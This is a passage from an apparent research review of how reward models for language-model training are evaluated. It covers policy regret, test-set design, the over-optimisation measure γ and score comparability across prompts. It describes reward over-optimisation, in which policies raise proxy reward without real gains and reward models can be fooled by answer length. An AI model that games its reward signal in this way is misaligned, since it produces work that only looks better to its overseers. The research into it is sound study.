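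On that evidence, a reward model could improve by 18.7 points without a clear benefit to the policy. However, Malik and colleagues report the best snapshot from each policy's training, so the comparison may hide some differences, such as one reward model leading to over-optimisation sooner than another.

The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different base models, and also dropped when they were trained on different prompts. Several of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model. For someone buying prompts, this suggests choosing ones similar to those the policy will train on.

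Wen and colleagues measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model itself. This ratio is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered, and the shortfall is called policy regret.

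Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-1,280 and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The difference is in the expected direction but not very reliable. A rerun of PPO with the same reward models, again with no divergence penalty, gave a correlation of only 0.48. With a moderate penalty it rose to 0.67, which would make sense if a policy that stays closer to its starting point is easier to predict.

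The results are more discouraging for maths, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N results but only 0.15 with the PPO results. These reward models learned mostly from general chat data, and the policy was trained on all subjects together, so the low PPO correlation may not apply to reward models built for maths. Still, the 2024 claim is about maths and best-of-N, and here the accuracy that predicted best-of-N results well was almost useless for predicting PPO results.

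PPO also seems to depend on a different part of the ranking than best-of-N does. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, while comparisons between middling and poor responses were more useful for best-of-N. A trained policy writes more high-scoring answers, so the reward model needs to tell very good answers from good ones.

### More responses in the test set

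Wen and colleagues compared test sets with the same total number of responses but different numbers of responses per prompt. Sets with fewer prompts and more responses to each usually predicted regret better, though the advantage shrank as the sets grew.

A test needs to check how the reward model ranks a range of answers. It doesn't need to teach the model about new prompts, so this advice may look like the opposite of the advice for training data. Using more responses per prompt also makes more pairs from the same total number of responses.

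Adding those extra pairs means more work if people have to label them. When Wen and colleagues instead kept the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who make mistakes, extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results, but the benefit soon faded. The extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### Measuring over-optimisation itself

A more expensive approach is to measure how far the proxy reward and true quality drift apart. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 publicly available reward models used in maths. They fitted the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues to both rewards and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

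γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here f is the curve fitted to true quality, g is the curve fitted to the proxy reward, and x is the square root of the divergence. γ is 0 if the curves coincide, and it grows as the proxy reward shows gains that don't appear in true quality. The researchers measured true quality either with a strong reward model or by whether the answers were correct.

The degree of over-optimisation, γ, predicted the results of policies trained with PPO well, with an R² above 0.7. This is encouraging because γ is measured using only responses from the untrained policy. But measuring it takes 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, so each reward model has to score more than 500,000 responses.

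Kim and colleagues then compared 16 test designs that need less computation. For maths, *RewardBench* compares a correct human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4. Results from this design were almost unrelated to γ, with an R² of at most 0.03. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the maths. Comparing three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models raised the R² to between 0.84 and 0.94.

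However, different tests are best at predicting γ and PPO results. One design with an R² close to 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83. The researchers advise using γ as a tool for designing tests rather than as the goal. A study of data scaling could report both γ and best-of-N scores to show whether more prompts delay over-optimisation or only improve the first part of the curve.

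### Scores that don't compare across prompts

Pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, and best-of-N can't reveal this. If a reward model adds 5 points to every response to one prompt, the same response still scores highest. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested what happens when a developer uses the scores to choose the best responses from many prompts at once, for example to build a fine-tuning dataset. The extra 5 points can then push good answers to other prompts out of the selection.

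Researchers trained small reward models on prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between responses, while another learned only the differences. They then used each version to keep the top 30% of responses to new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned only the differences ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it kept were rated 0.12 points lower for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

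Subtracting each prompt's typical score doesn't fix this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did so for six published reward models, the helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although the ranking within each prompt was unchanged. Some prompts have better answers on average than others, and the subtraction removes that information.

Adding prompts doesn't change the pairwise loss, so it won't necessarily solve the problem either. The problem should be smaller in maths, where right-or-wrong labels set a common standard. It also shouldn't affect the policy training of Hou and colleagues, who subtract the average score of the responses to each prompt before updating the policy. It could matter more for data selection, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference in a preliminary comparison of models they fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction.
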